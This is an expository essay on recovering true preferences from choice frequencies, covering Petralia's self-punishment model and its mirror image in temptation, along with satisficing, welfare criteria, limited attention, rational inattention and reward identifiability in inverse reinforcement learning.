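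The central theorem is that a table of choice frequencies can come from self-punishment if and only if it has an ordered composition. Any order that satisfies this condition can serve as the true preference that explains the table, and the choice frequencies from the full menu are then the probabilities of its distortions.

The distortions of a given preference are a single-crossing family, since each pair of items changes places exactly once as the number of demoted items rises. This approach improves on the general single-crossing method of Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu, in which the researcher has to supply the order of the alternatives, because here the researcher can infer the order from the choice frequencies. However, it allows a much narrower class of rankings.

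### Recovering the canteen customer's ranking

Trying every possible order would be slow, so Petralia gives an algorithm that builds the order from the top, one item at a time. These are the frequencies for the canteen, where the pasta in the original example is fettuccine:

| Menu | Pizza | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, pasta, salad | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Pizza, pasta | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
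| Pizza, salad | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |
| Pasta, salad | – | 0.4 | 0.6 |

1. **Find an item with the same frequency in every menu of two or more.** Pizza has 0.3 in all three of its menus. Pasta's frequency ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, and salad's rises from 0.6 to 0.7 when pasta is missing. Pizza is first.
2. **Find an item that inherits the favourite's share.** When pizza is missing, the second-best item should receive pizza's 0.3 in addition to its own full-menu share. Pasta does, since 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Against pizza alone it should take everything that pizza doesn't, and it does, since 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Salad would need a share of 0.9 against pasta but has only 0.6. Pasta is second.
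3. **Check the remaining item.** Salad should take whatever the items above it leave. That is 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 from the full menu, 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 against pizza, and 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6 against pasta. All three match, so salad is last.

The algorithm therefore returns pizza, then pasta, then salad as the true preference. It puts probability 0.3 on the true preference itself, 0.1 on the distortion that demotes pizza, and 0.6 on the distortion that demotes both pizza and pasta.

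With more items, each step works the same way, but the item must match in every menu that contains it, whether or not the menu also contains items already placed. If no remaining item matches at some step, the table has no ordered composition and self-punishment cannot explain it.

### When more than one true preference fits

Even if a table passes this test, more than one true preference may explain it. The mixtures in this model always satisfy Turansick's condition, so any other true preference that explains the table must produce the same rankings with the same probabilities. The remaining problem is the one Rubinstein and Salant posed, which is to find the true preferences that have all of those rankings among their distortions. The exact probabilities don't affect the answer, as long as they are positive.

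Two different true preferences share at most two distortions. When they share two, each shared distortion is the complete reversal of one of the preferences. For example, abcd and adcb share dcba, which reverses abcd, and bcda, which reverses adcb. A person who sometimes follows a complete reversal sometimes chooses their worst item from the full menu, because the reversal ranks that item first.

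This explains the uniqueness theorem. If self-punishment can explain the table, it identifies a single true preference if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- the person chooses at least three different items from the full menu with positive probability;
- the person chooses exactly two, and neither is the worst item in the true preference.

The canteen customer chooses all three dishes, so the answer is unique. It is also unique for a person who chooses pizza 95% of the time and demotes only pizza the other 5%, because that person eats pasta when pizza is demoted and never chooses salad from the full menu.

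When a person chooses exactly two items from the full menu and one of them is the worst in their true preference, exactly two true preferences fit. Both have the same items in the same order above the two chosen items, and they rank the rest in opposite orders. Suppose a person follows bcda half the time and dcba the other half. They choose b and d equally often from the full menu and never choose a if anything else is available. Both abcd and adcb explain this behaviour. Both put a first and c third, but b is above d only in abcd.

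The disagreement is total when the better of the two chosen items is the favourite. Suppose a person follows abcd 90% of the time and its reverse, dcba, 10% of the time. They may truly prefer abcd and punish themselves as harshly as possible 10% of the time, or truly prefer dcba and do so 90% of the time. The algorithm can start with either end of the ranking, because a is chosen 90% of the time from every menu that contains it, and d 10% of the time. It runs to completion from both starting points and returns opposite true preferences.

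Choosing abcd because the person follows it far more often requires the extra assumption that the ranking followed most often is the true one. This assumption gives the wrong answer for the canteen customer, who follows the reverse of the true preference 60% of the time.

A person who always chooses the same item from the full menu always follows the same ranking. This is the hardest case in the self-punishment model, because there are at least as many possible true preferences as items, although economists would normally consider it the easiest because the choices never conflict. Someone who always follows the ranking abcd might truly prefer abcd and never punish themselves, or truly prefer dabc and always demote one item, dcab and always demote two, or dcba and always demote three. In three of these four explanations, d is the person's favourite, although they never choose it when anything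 else is available.

Tables close to these exceptions also cause difficulties, even where the theorem guarantees a unique answer. Suppose the true preference is pizza, pasta, salad, and the person demotes nothing 89% of the time, pizza alone 1% of the time, and both pizza and pasta 10% of the time. The person sometimes chooses each of the three dishes, so only one true preference fits the table exactly. Now suppose the true preference is the opposite, salad, pasta, pizza, and the person demotes nothing 10% of the time, salad alone 1% of the time, and both salad and pasta 89% of the time. The two tables differ only when the menu is pizza and salad, where salad's share is 11% in the first and 10% in the second. An observer would need nearly 4,000 lunches from that menu before the gap reached two standard errors, and no other difference between the tables would help them tell the two opposite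 preferences apart.

### The degree of self-punishment

Petralia also proposes a measure of how severe the self-punishment is. Each explanation that fits the table has a largest number of items that the person ever demotes. The *degree of self-punishment* is the smallest of these numbers.

If the person chooses at least two items from the full menu, we can find the degree by counting the items ranked above the lowest-ranked one they ever take from that menu, using the recovered ranking. The canteen customer sometimes takes salad, which is third, so the degree is 2. For the person who skips only pizza on 5% of days, it is 1. When two true preferences fit, both give the same degree (3 in the 90/10 example), so we can't use it to choose between them.

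The definition assigns a degree of 0 to a person who always takes the same item, because one possible explanation of their choices involves no self-punishment, though the person may still punish themselves.

The degree measures how harsh the worst punishment is, regardless of how often it happens. A person who reverses their ranking at one lunch in a thousand has the same degree as one who does it at every other lunch. The measure is also very sensitive to mistakes. If a person choosing among ten dishes takes the worst one by accident even once, the degree inferred from their lowest-ranked choice is 9, the maximum.

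### How much data the method needs

The canteen example has only four menus of two or more dishes. With ten dishes there are 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 such menus, and the algorithm uses them all. Its first step alone compares a dish's frequency in 511 menus. Collecting 100 lunches from each menu would take about 277 years if the customer ate one lunch a day. The probabilities of the distortions would have to stay the same throughout, and could not depend on which dishes were on offer. Pooling data from many people would be quicker, but they would all need to have the same true preference.

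An observer who assumes the self-punishment model is correct can determine the true preference from the full menu and the 45 pairs, as long as the person sometimes chooses each item from the full menu. That takes 46 menus instead of 1,013. In each pair, the person chooses the better item with the probability that they have not demoted it, and this probability rises with each step down the true preference. The other 967 menus are useful for testing whether the model is correct.

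An ordered composition must satisfy many conditions. Once the observer has proposed an order for ten items, nine frequencies from the full menu fix the probabilities of the distortions, and the model then predicts the other 4,088 independent frequencies exactly. A real person's choices would be very unlikely to meet so many conditions by coincidence, so a match would strongly support the model. But the conditions are equalities, so almost any disturbance to the frequencies violates them. Falmagne's conditions are inequalities, and a table of frequencies that satisfies them by a clear margin still satisfies them after a small disturbance.

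Sampling error alone can cause this. Suppose the canteen customer follows the model perfectly and the observer records 100 lunches from each of the three menus that include pizza. Pizza's true share is 30% in all three, but the chance that the three recorded shares are equal is about 0.4%, so pizza fails the first step in nearly every such sample.

Occasional random choices cause the same failure even with perfect knowledge of the frequencies. Suppose that on 5% of days the customer isn't paying attention and takes any dish on the menu with equal probability. Pizza's share of the full menu becomes

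0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.302,

while its share of a menu of two becomes

0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.31.

These are not equal, and the frequencies of pasta and salad vary much more. No dish passes the first step, so the algorithm stops without placing any. Yet the model is almost right. The difference between 0.302 and 0.31 is so small that an observer would need about 24,000 lunches from each menu for it to reach two standard errors.

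With three dishes, the Block-Marschak polynomials still recover the whole mixture, because choosing at random is equivalent to drawing from all six rankings with equal probability. The three distortions of pizza, pasta, salad have 97.5% of the probability, and the other three rankings share the remaining 2.5%. From these figures, a reader could guess that most choices came from the three distortions and a few were random. This method doesn't work with four or more dishes, because a mixture that includes every ranking is then never the only one that fits the choice probabilities.

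### Working with imperfect data

The September 2025 version of Petralia's paper contains no estimator for sampled data and no statistical test. Its results describe what an observer could conclude from exact frequencies. Applying the model to real choices would require a way to decide whether the equalities hold closely enough.

Researchers have built such methods for related models. Estimated choice frequencies typically don't fit any mixture of rankings exactly, so *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) provides a test of whether the misfit is larger than sampling error would explain. In data on consumers' demand for three goods between 1975 and 1982, the estimates did not fit exactly, but the p-value was 0.17, so the test gave no strong reason to reject random utility.

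A test of self-punishment could examine each possible true preference in turn. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) takes a similar approach for people who overlook some of the items on a menu. The test works even when some menus are missing, but it may then fail to reject a preference that the model rules out, however large the sample. Missing menus also matter less once the observer has proposed a true preference, because the distortions of that preference form an ordered series. *Random utility models with ordered types and domains* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2020) analyses models built on such series without requiring a particularly rich collection of menus.

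The same two economists have a method that applies to the self-punishment model directly. Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior*, ask what is the largest fraction of the data that a model can explain. They write the observed frequencies as

observed = λ × predicted + (1 − λ) × residual,

where the residual can be any table of choice frequencies at all. For a given prediction, we divide each observed frequency by the predicted one, and the smallest of these ratios is the largest possible λ. We then look for the prediction that makes λ as large as possible. This works with any collection of menus, and for any model whose possible predictions form a closed set, as those of the self-punishment model do.

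For the food table with 5% random choices, the best explanation accounts for 99.2% of the data, and its true preference is pizza, then pasta, then salad. The estimated probabilities of the three distortions are 0.304, 0.104 and 0.592, close to the original 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The method therefore recovers the right ranking from data on which the exact algorithm could not start.

The second-best true preference is the exact opposite ranking (salad, pasta, pizza), which accounts for 89.7%. A lead of less than ten percentage points is decisive only if the model leaves very little unexplained. Apesteguia and Ballester applied their method to the pooled choices of 87 people between pairs of lotteries. A single fixed ranking explained 51% of the data, the Luce rule explained 74%, and a single-crossing mixture, the best of the four models they tried, explained 78%. The mixture therefore left 22% unexplained,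 more than twice the gap between the canteen customer's two opposite rankings.

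## How the assumed distortion class decides the answer

When 5% of the canteen customer's choices were random, the runner-up among the possible true preferences was the exact opposite of the right one. Now suppose the observer keeps the original data but assumes a different rule, in which pizza is a temptation the customer sometimes gives in to rather than a pleasure they deny themselves. This rule fits the original table exactly, but only if the true preference is salad, pasta, pizza, which is that same opposite ranking.

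### Self-punishment and temptation

Suppose the customer wants to eat healthily, and so truly ranks salad first, pasta second and pizza last. On good days they keep to this ranking. On worse days they allow themselves anything at least as healthy as pasta and choose by taste within that limit, so they rank pasta first, salad second and pizza last. On the worst days they set no limit and rank all three dishes by taste, with pizza first, pasta second and salad last. In general, temptation reverses the order of the top k items in the true ranking and leaves the others where they were. The number k runs from 1, which changes nothing, to n, the total number of items, which reverses the whole ranking.

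Self-punishment produces exactly the same rankings from the opposite true preference. To see this, start with the ranking x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Its reverse is xₙ, …, x₂, x₁. Reversing the first k items of that gives

xₙ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₋ₖ, …, x₂, x₁.

With i = n − k, this ranking is xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ, xᵢ, …, x₂, x₁, which is the i-th distortion of the original ranking under self-punishment. As k runs from 1 to n, i runs from n − 1 down to 0, so the two classes contain the same n rankings.

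| Ranking the person follows | Self-punishment: items demoted from abc or abcd | Temptation: items reversed in cba or dcba |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 3 |
| bca | 1 | 2 |
| cba | 2 | 1 |
| abcd | 0 | 4 |
| bcda | 1 | 3 |
| cdba | 2 | 2 |
| dcba | 3 | 1 |

Temptation can therefore explain any table that self-punishment explains, but with the opposite true preference. The uniqueness theorem also carries over, so if only one true preference fits under self-punishment, only its reverse fits under temptation. In the canteen, the customer follows their true preference at 30% of lunches under self-punishment and at 60% under temptation. The two models predict the same frequencies for every menu, so observing more lunches can't distinguish them.

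Petralia comes close to this point when describing each distortion as a kind of compromise between the true preference and its negation, which for food means between taste and nutrition. But the choices don't show which of the two is the preference and which is the negation. In another of Petralia's examples, a person divides money with a stranger, keeping 99% of it half the time, 75% three times in ten, and 50% the rest of the time. Petralia describes this person as greedy and feeling guilty about it, but a fair-minded person who sometimes gives in to greed would make the same choices.

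To decide between the two accounts, an observer needs other evidence, such as what makes the choices change. Petralia cites an experiment by Nelissen and Zeelenberg about students who fail an exam and can then join their friends on holiday. Their willingness to go was low, and lower still when they couldn't resit the exam. Temptation doesn't easily explain this, since failing an exam doesn't make a holiday less enjoyable. Similarly, self-punishment becomes more likely if the canteen customer eats more salad after letting a friend down, and temptation becomes more likely if they eat more pizza when tired.

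Stated regret is harder to interpret. A person who gave in to temptation would regret the pizza, but so might a guilty person who thinks they didn't deserve it. Choosing a canteen that serves no pizza is ambiguous too. It could be a precaution against temptation, but Petralia suggests that self-punishing people may also restrict their options this way.

### A favourite that the person never chooses

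Suppose a person follows the first, second and third distortions of wxyz, which are xyzw, yzxw and zyxw, one third of the time each. All three rank w last, so the person never chooses w if anything else is available.

Under the self-punishment model, w must be the person's favourite, although most observers would conclude that the person likes w least. In this model, every distortion that demotes anything puts the true favourite last. At most one of the three rankings can be the true preference, so at least two must put the favourite last, and the item they put last is w. The theorem also determines the rest of the order, because the person sometimes chooses each of three items from the full menu.

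Under temptation, the true preference is zyxw. Counting which item wins more often in each pair would give a third answer, yzxw, because y beats z, y beats x, and z beats x, each two thirds of the time.

This example may look contrived, but an observer could easily create one like it by accident. Suppose the canteen also offers a stale sandwich, which the customer never eats if there is anything else. Their three rankings are now

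- pizza, pasta, salad, sandwich (30%);
- pasta, salad, pizza, sandwich (10%);
- salad, pasta, pizza, sandwich (60%).

These are the first three distortions of the ranking sandwich, pizza, pasta, salad. The model therefore fits the new table perfectly, but only if the stale sandwich is the customer's favourite and they deny themselves the sandwich at every lunch. For any number of dishes, if self-punishment fits a table, it also fits the table made by adding an item that the person always ranks last, with the new item at the top of the inferred ranking.

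Under this model, the sandwich can't simply be unappetising. If pizza were the true favourite and the sandwich the true last choice, a customer who demoted only pizza would eat the sandwich before the pizza, which this customer never does. The observer could leave the sandwich out of the data only if they already knew that the customer doesn't want it.

### Starting from a mental process

Rubinstein and Salant derive the distortion class from a proposal about how the person decides. One of their examples uses *satisficing*, which Herbert Simon described in 1955. The person looks at the options in a fixed order and takes the first one that is good enough. If none is, they go back and take the best. The threshold for "good enough" varies from day to day.

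Suppose a person looks at a, b and c in alphabetical order and stops at the first option that is good enough, or takes the best one if none is. On Mondays they choose c whenever it is available and otherwise a. On Fridays they choose a whenever it is available and otherwise c. To reach c on a Monday, they have to pass over a and b, so c must be better than both. Since a is not good enough on Mondays, they must choose it over b because it is better. On Fridays their standards are lower, so they stop at a. Their true preference is therefore c first, then a, then b.

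Other assumptions lead to other conclusions from the same two rankings.

| Assumption | True preference |
|---|---|
| Satisficing, with the options seen in the order a, b, c | c, then a, then b |
| Satisficing, with the options seen in the order c, b, a | a, then c, then b |
| Self-punishment | b is best; a and c could be in either order |
| Temptation | b is worst; a and c could be in either order |

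The first two rows differ only in the order the person saw the options in. That order is a property of the list rather than the person, and many records of choices omit it.

Rubinstein and Salant suggest trying several proposals, rejecting any that the data contradict, and keeping every preference that could be the true one under any of the rest. One proposal they consider is that the person is a satisficer who can't go back and has to take the last option if nothing was good enough. Such a person would reach c on a Monday only if neither a nor b was good enough, and would therefore choose b from a menu of a and b. The person in the example chooses a, so the proposal fails. This test can only separate proposals that predict different choices, so it can't separate self-punishment from temptation.

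Assuming a distortion class can also lead an observer to infer the opposite of a preference that the person expresses every time. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person ranks four options as cbad on one occasion and dbac on another, with b above a both times. The observer assumes that if a report reverses two options, it also reverses everything that truly lies between them. The two reports disagree about c and d, so one of them has that pair backwards. If a and b truly lie between c and d, that report has a and b backwards too, so a is truly better than b. Rubinstein and Salant rule out the other possibilities, leaving only cabd and dabc, which both put a above b.

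To defend a conclusion like this, an observer needs evidence about how the person made the choice. A satisficer who finds an early option good enough should never look at the later ones, and adding options to the end of the list should not make the decision take longer. A record of what the person looked at, or of their response times, could therefore support or undermine the assumption that they were satisficing.

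### Refusing to overrule the person

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define what is good for a person directly by choice, which avoids assuming a distortion class. On this view, choices deserve respect because they are the person's choices, whether or not they reveal some deeper objective. An option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. When choices conflict, the criterion does not rank the two options. Bernheim and Rangel prove that these comparisons never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling choice.

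By this criterion, x, y and z are all better than w, which ranks first under self-punishment. In the Monday and Friday example, a and c are both better than b, but neither is better than the other. The criterion doesn't rank any of the canteen customer's dishes, because the customer sometimes chooses each dish from every menu that offers it. Rubinstein and Salant object that the criterion usually makes few comparisons, and even fewer as the data grow. One mistaken choice in a thousand lunches is enough to remove a comparison.

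Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst exclude some choices, for instance because the situation confused or manipulated the person. They give the example of someone who prefers y to x in advance but chooses x when the time comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because distance in time protects it from lapses of self-control, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel say that the pattern of choices can't determine which view is right.

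The same problem arises in the canteen example. Suppose the observer knows which days the customer was strict. Pizza ranks first if the observer keeps only the lax days, but salad ranks first if they keep only the strictest days. Choosing which days to exclude therefore still requires deciding whether the customer was punishing themselves on strict days or giving in to temptation on lax ones. The method's advantage is that the observer has to make this decision openly and can decline to make it.

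*Behavioral Welfare Economics* recommends the approach because it avoids "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about people's objectives and how these relate to their choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects more fundamentally to the search for true preferences. Many behavioural economists picture a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that psychological mechanisms distort before the person chooses. The paper argues that this picture is psychologically and philosophically problematic. If that is right, the canteen customer may just want different things on different days, and a distortion class could give a unique answer even though there is no single true preference to recover.

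### Choices that need an excuse

*A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) assumes that people have a true preference but feel unable to act on parts of it. In this model, a person has a set of rankings that they think a good and reasonable person might hold. They consider only options that come first in at least one of these rankings, and choose the one they truly like best.

Ridout applies the model to a 1979 experiment in which people chose between an empty room and one occupied by a stranger in a wheelchair. When both rooms showed the same film, people typically did not choose the empty room. When the films were different, they typically did, since they could use their taste in films as an excuse.

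Consider someone with three options: the first film alone, the second film alone, and the first film with the stranger. In pairs, they choose

- the first film alone over the second film alone;
- the first film with the stranger over the first film alone;
- the second film alone over the first film with the stranger.

These choices form a cycle, so no single ranking explains them. Ridout supposes that the person chooses the second film alone when all three options are available, and shows that this is enough to recover the true preference. In the model, people pass over an option they like better than their choice only when they have no excuse for it. Removing such an option from that menu or any larger one doesn't change what they choose. Removing the second film from the full menu does change the choice, so the person must like it less than the first film alone, which they chose over it.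 Removing the option with the stranger from the full menu also changes the choice, so the person must like it less than the second film alone. The true preference is therefore the first film alone, then the second film alone, then the first film with the stranger.

This conclusion depends on what counts as an excuse. Ridout requires each excuse to be a complete and consistent ranking. An earlier model by Cherepanov and colleagues allows looser excuses. Under that model, the same choices show only that the person prefers watching the first film alone to watching the second film alone, so they might like sitting with the stranger best.

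An experimenter could test the model by comparing people's choices under high and low pressure to justify themselves. The model predicts that less pressure gives people more usable excuses without changing their true preferences. Ridout cites a study by Hamman and colleagues in which people made blatantly selfish decisions when an agent carried them out. However, Ridout intends the model to cover people who justify themselves to their own "better selves" as well as to others, so even anonymous choices may not show what someone truly prefers.

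### What the person noticed

People can also fail to choose their favourite because they didn't notice it. In models of *limited consideration*, a person notices some of the options on the menu and picks the best of those. Without further restrictions, these models can fit any behaviour. Suppose the canteen customer notices only one dish at each lunch and eats it. Their preferences then never affect what they eat, so any true preference is consistent with any table of choices.

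Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, study two restrictions. The first is that the distribution of preferences is the same for every menu. The second is that enlarging a menu never makes a person more likely to consider exactly a given set of options. They prove that neither restriction alone rules out any table, but the two together rule out some.

Even with both restrictions, the choices reveal nothing about the canteen customer's preferences. If the customer notices only one dish at a time, their preferences can stay fixed, and the second restriction requires only that no dish's share rises when the canteen adds another. Every table of choice shares that a mixture of rankings can produce meets this requirement. So limited consideration allows every possible ranking for all the tables from which self-punishment recovers a unique true preference.

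Choices become informative when adding an option raises another's share. In the earlier decoy example, adding a small pizza raised the ordinary pizza's share from 50% to 65%. Suppose the buyer has one fixed ranking. Under the second restriction, adding the small pizza can't make them more likely to consider any set of options that excludes it, so purchases of the ordinary pizza from such sets still make up at most 50% of all choices. In at least 15% of choices, then, the buyer considered both pizzas and bought the ordinary one, so they prefer it to the small one.

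Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, tested these ideas in an online experiment with 2,135 people and 12,297 choices. People had to solve a simple task to understand each option, and the researchers varied the task's difficulty while keeping the options the same. A harder task could affect which options people considered but gave them no reason to change what they wanted.

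When the researchers combined the data from all three difficulty levels, they rejected random utility. They could not reject a limited-consideration model, in which people have different preferences and consider each possible set of options with a probability that depends on a fixed weight. Random utility fit the easiest and hardest levels separately, but it needed different preferences for each, while the limited-consideration model could account for all three levels with the same preferences. A model can therefore fit a set of choices well and still recover the wrong preferences. The researchers estimated that up to 24% of people chose something other than their best option at the hardest level, 17% at the middle level and 4% at the easiest.

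Direct evidence about attention is easier to get than evidence about guilt or temptation. Kashaev and Aguiar list studies that used eye-tracking, mouse-tracking, additional surveys and changes in which products were available. If the canteen customer looks at the pizza every day and still takes the salad, the observer can rule out that they didn't notice the pizza. The remaining explanations are self-punishment, temptation and a sincere liking for salad.

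### Deciding how much to find out

In models of *rational inattention*, people choose how much to learn about their options, weighing the benefit of a better decision against the cost of information. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, worked out in November 2026 what choices reveal about such people. In their model, the probability of choosing x is

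P(x) = p(x)·exp(v(x)/λ) / Σ p(y)·exp(v(y)/λ).

Here v(x) is the true payoff of x, λ is the cost of information, and p(x) is how likely the person was to choose x before learning anything about this occasion. If p is the same for every option, this is the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1/λ.

An observer who wrongly assumes the Boltzmann rule will mistake expectations for preferences. Suppose a person chooses salad twice as often as pizza on a certain kind of day, but was four times as likely to choose salad before learning anything about the day. The formula then gives pizza the higher payoff by λ·ln 2, while the Boltzmann rule would give salad the higher payoff by the same amount. The person may also expect so little of an option that p is zero, in which case they never choose it, however good it turns out to be.

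Kristensen and Zhu divide each payoff into a part that the person already knows, such as the price, and a part they are uncertain about. They ask whether a researcher can recover how the observable features of the options affect each part. The researcher can do this for the uncertain part, given enough variation in the data and a choice of scale, even if the person has mistaken beliefs and the researcher doesn't know what they are.

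The known part is harder to recover because it affects what the person tries to find out. If the researcher observes everything that affects the payoffs and the cost of information, they can recover the known part as long as they know the person's initial beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. A researcher who doesn't know the beliefs has to specify some of the known part in advance, but can then recover the rest along with the beliefs. When people also differ in ways that the researcher can't observe, Kristensen and Zhu have no general result for the known part if the beliefs are completely unknown. But they prove that the researcher can recover it, under further conditions, if the person's beliefs are close enough to the truth.

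All these results require the researcher to know which features the person knew from the start, which they had to find out, and which affect the cost of finding out. The researcher needs different models for a shopper who has seen the price and one who would have to look it up. Kristensen and Zhu know of no method for sorting features into these groups from the choices themselves.

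## Inferring rewards from sequences of actions when the choice rule is known

Many choices matter mainly for their consequences. A person who buys a gym membership is paying for the chance to exercise, and may exercise only because of how they will feel afterwards. An observer has to separate how much the person likes each action from how much they like its consequences. This is difficult even if the observer knows exactly how the person turns rewards into choices.

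*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a gym example with three states. In the first, a person either buys a membership (reward −1) or goes home (reward 0). A member then either exercises (reward −16) or goes home (reward 0). Someone who has exercised enjoys the benefits one step later (reward 30).

### From choice frequencies to action values

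If the discount factor is γ, a reward that is t steps away counts for γ^t of its full size. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the action value of the best action there. If γ is 0.9, exercising has a value of −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, and buying a membership has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9. Going home has a value of 0 in both states.

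The *Boltzmann policy* applies the Boltzmann choice rule to action values, so the person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)). For any two actions a and b, the log-odds are therefore

ln(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = β · (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

If we call 1/β the noise level, the log-odds equal the difference in action value divided by the noise level. Someone who picks a over b 73% of the time has log-odds of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, so the value of a exceeds that of b by about one noise level. With a noise level of 10, the gym member exercises 75% of the time.

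A person who always took the best action would reveal less about their rewards. If the member exercised every time, the observer would know that exercising beats going home, but not whether it is better by 11 or by 0.01. Mistakes help the observer estimate this difference because the person makes them less often when the difference is larger.

Inferring rewards from actions only works if the frequency of mistakes depends on how much reward they lose. Some early work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed instead that the person takes the best action 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. With five actions, the person takes the best one 76% of the time, however much better it is than the others. *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) shows that such mistakes leave the reward only partly identified. In simulated grid worlds, replacing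 them with random shocks to the value of each action, as economists do, solved the problem.

Maximum-entropy models and dynamic discrete choice use the same softmax formula but calculate Q differently. In place of the value of the best action in the next state, they use

V(s′) = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β·Q(s′, a)),

which is higher when the next state offers more good options. Suppose a walker can take one road to a café or another road to a fork with a café on each side. All three cafés are equally good, and the walker doesn't discount. Under the Boltzmann policy, the two roads have the same value, so the walker goes to the first café half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time. In the other models, the fork is worth (1/β)·ln 2 more, and the walker visits each café a third of the time. Rawat and Rust note that the Boltzmann version favours paths with fewer branches. An observer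 therefore has to know which version applies, because three equal shares mean equally good cafés in one and better cafés at the fork in the other.

### Why the reward is still not unique

The log-odds show that exercising is worth 11 more than going home, but not how much of that comes from the exercise itself and how much from its later benefits. A person who dislikes exercise (−16) but enjoys its benefits (30) behaves in exactly the same way as one who enjoys the exercise itself (11) and gets nothing from it later.

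This is an example of *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for the end of the process, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

In the gym example, let Φ be 30 in the state where the person enjoys the benefits and 0 elsewhere. The reward for exercising becomes −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, and the reward for the benefits becomes 30 − 30 = 0.

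The policy stays the same for the following reasons.

1. When the person moves to a state s′, the formula adds γ·Φ(s′) to their reward. One step later, it subtracts Φ(s′), which discounting reduces to γ·Φ(s′). The two amounts cancel.
2. This happens at every later state, so the only term left is −Φ(s) for the state s in which the person is choosing.
3. That term is the same for every action available in s. All the action values there change by the same amount, so the differences between them, and hence the choice probabilities, don't change.

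Rawat and Rust give an extreme case. In the maximum-entropy model with a noise level of 1, the reward r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) explains any policy π that gives every action some probability. The exponentials of these rewards sum to 1 in every state, so every state has a value of ln 1 = 0 and the value of future states does not affect the choice. Even the most far-sighted behaviour can therefore be explained perfectly without reference to the person's plans.

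### When the ambiguity is harmless

A reward can also depend on what happens after the action, which creates a second kind of ambiguity. Suppose a bus is late half the time, and a passenger gets a reward of 6 when it is on time and 2 when it is late. The average is 4, and the passenger would take the bus equally often if the two rewards were swapped. Only the average affects behaviour, so an observer can't tell how the reward depends on the outcome.

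Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that Boltzmann and maximum-entropy behaviour determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over outcomes, if the observer knows the noise level, the discount factor and how actions lead to new states. If the noise level is unknown, the only further ambiguity is a positive scale factor, because doubling every reward and the noise level leaves behaviour unchanged. Optimal behaviour is compatible with many more rewards, because for any choice of state values, some reward gives the best actions in each state exactly that state's value and all other actions less.

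| Observed behaviour | What all the rewards that fit it agree on, in the same environment |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | How every policy ranks against every other |
| Maximum-entropy | How every policy ranks against every other |
| Optimal, using every action that ties for best | Which policies are best |
| Optimal, but sometimes leaving out tied actions | Not always even which policies are best |

The ambiguity is therefore harmless for an assistant that learns from Boltzmann behaviour and plans for the same person in the same environment with the same discount factor, because it can use any reward function that fits the behaviour. An assistant that learns from optimal behaviour can also find the best policy if the behaviour shows all the ties between optimal actions. But if that policy becomes unavailable, the assistant may be unable to identify the second-best one.

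These guarantees no longer hold if the environment changes. If an injury took away all the benefits of exercise, the person who dislikes exercise would quit and the one who enjoys it would carry on. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to new states, even a tiny change in a single state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour differ as much as possible in the new environment.

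The bus example shows why such a small change is enough. Suppose we add 1,000,000 to the reward when the bus is on time and subtract 1,000,000 when it is late. If the bus is on time exactly half the time, these amounts average to zero and don't affect behaviour. If punctuality improves to 51%, the average becomes 20,000, which outweighs everything else the passenger cares about. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, because the amounts that potential shaping adds and subtracts cancel only at the original factor.

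These are worst cases. A learner that favored explanations with small rewards would never infer that a passenger cares a million times more about punctuality than about anything else. But it might still choose the wrong explanation for the gym member, since both are ordinary ones.

### States are not menus

In random utility theory, an observer learns about preferences by seeing the same alternatives on many menus. A state resembles a menu because it offers a set of actions, and the policy gives the choice frequencies. But turning left at one junction is a different alternative from turning left at another, because it leads somewhere else, so each alternative usually appears on only one menu. A complete table for five alternatives covers 26 menus of two or more, while a state with five actions supplies one. The observer can then calculate only the Block-Marschak polynomials that equal the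 choice frequencies. These are never negative, so every policy passes the test for random utility.

Occasionally an alternative disappears from the menu. If roadworks close one of three roads at a junction, the observer can check whether either of the other roads now gets a smaller share of drivers. The test is valid only if the closure doesn't change what the other roads are worth to drivers. Their worth would change if diverted traffic slowed them down, or if one of them led back to the closed road.

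Without many menus, the observer has to assume more, starting with the distribution of the noise. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that the Gumbel distribution can't be tested with records of states and actions, because other continuous distributions would fit equally well. Recent methods have dropped other assumptions but kept this one. For example, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* allows the reward and the dynamics to take any form but keeps the softmax rule.

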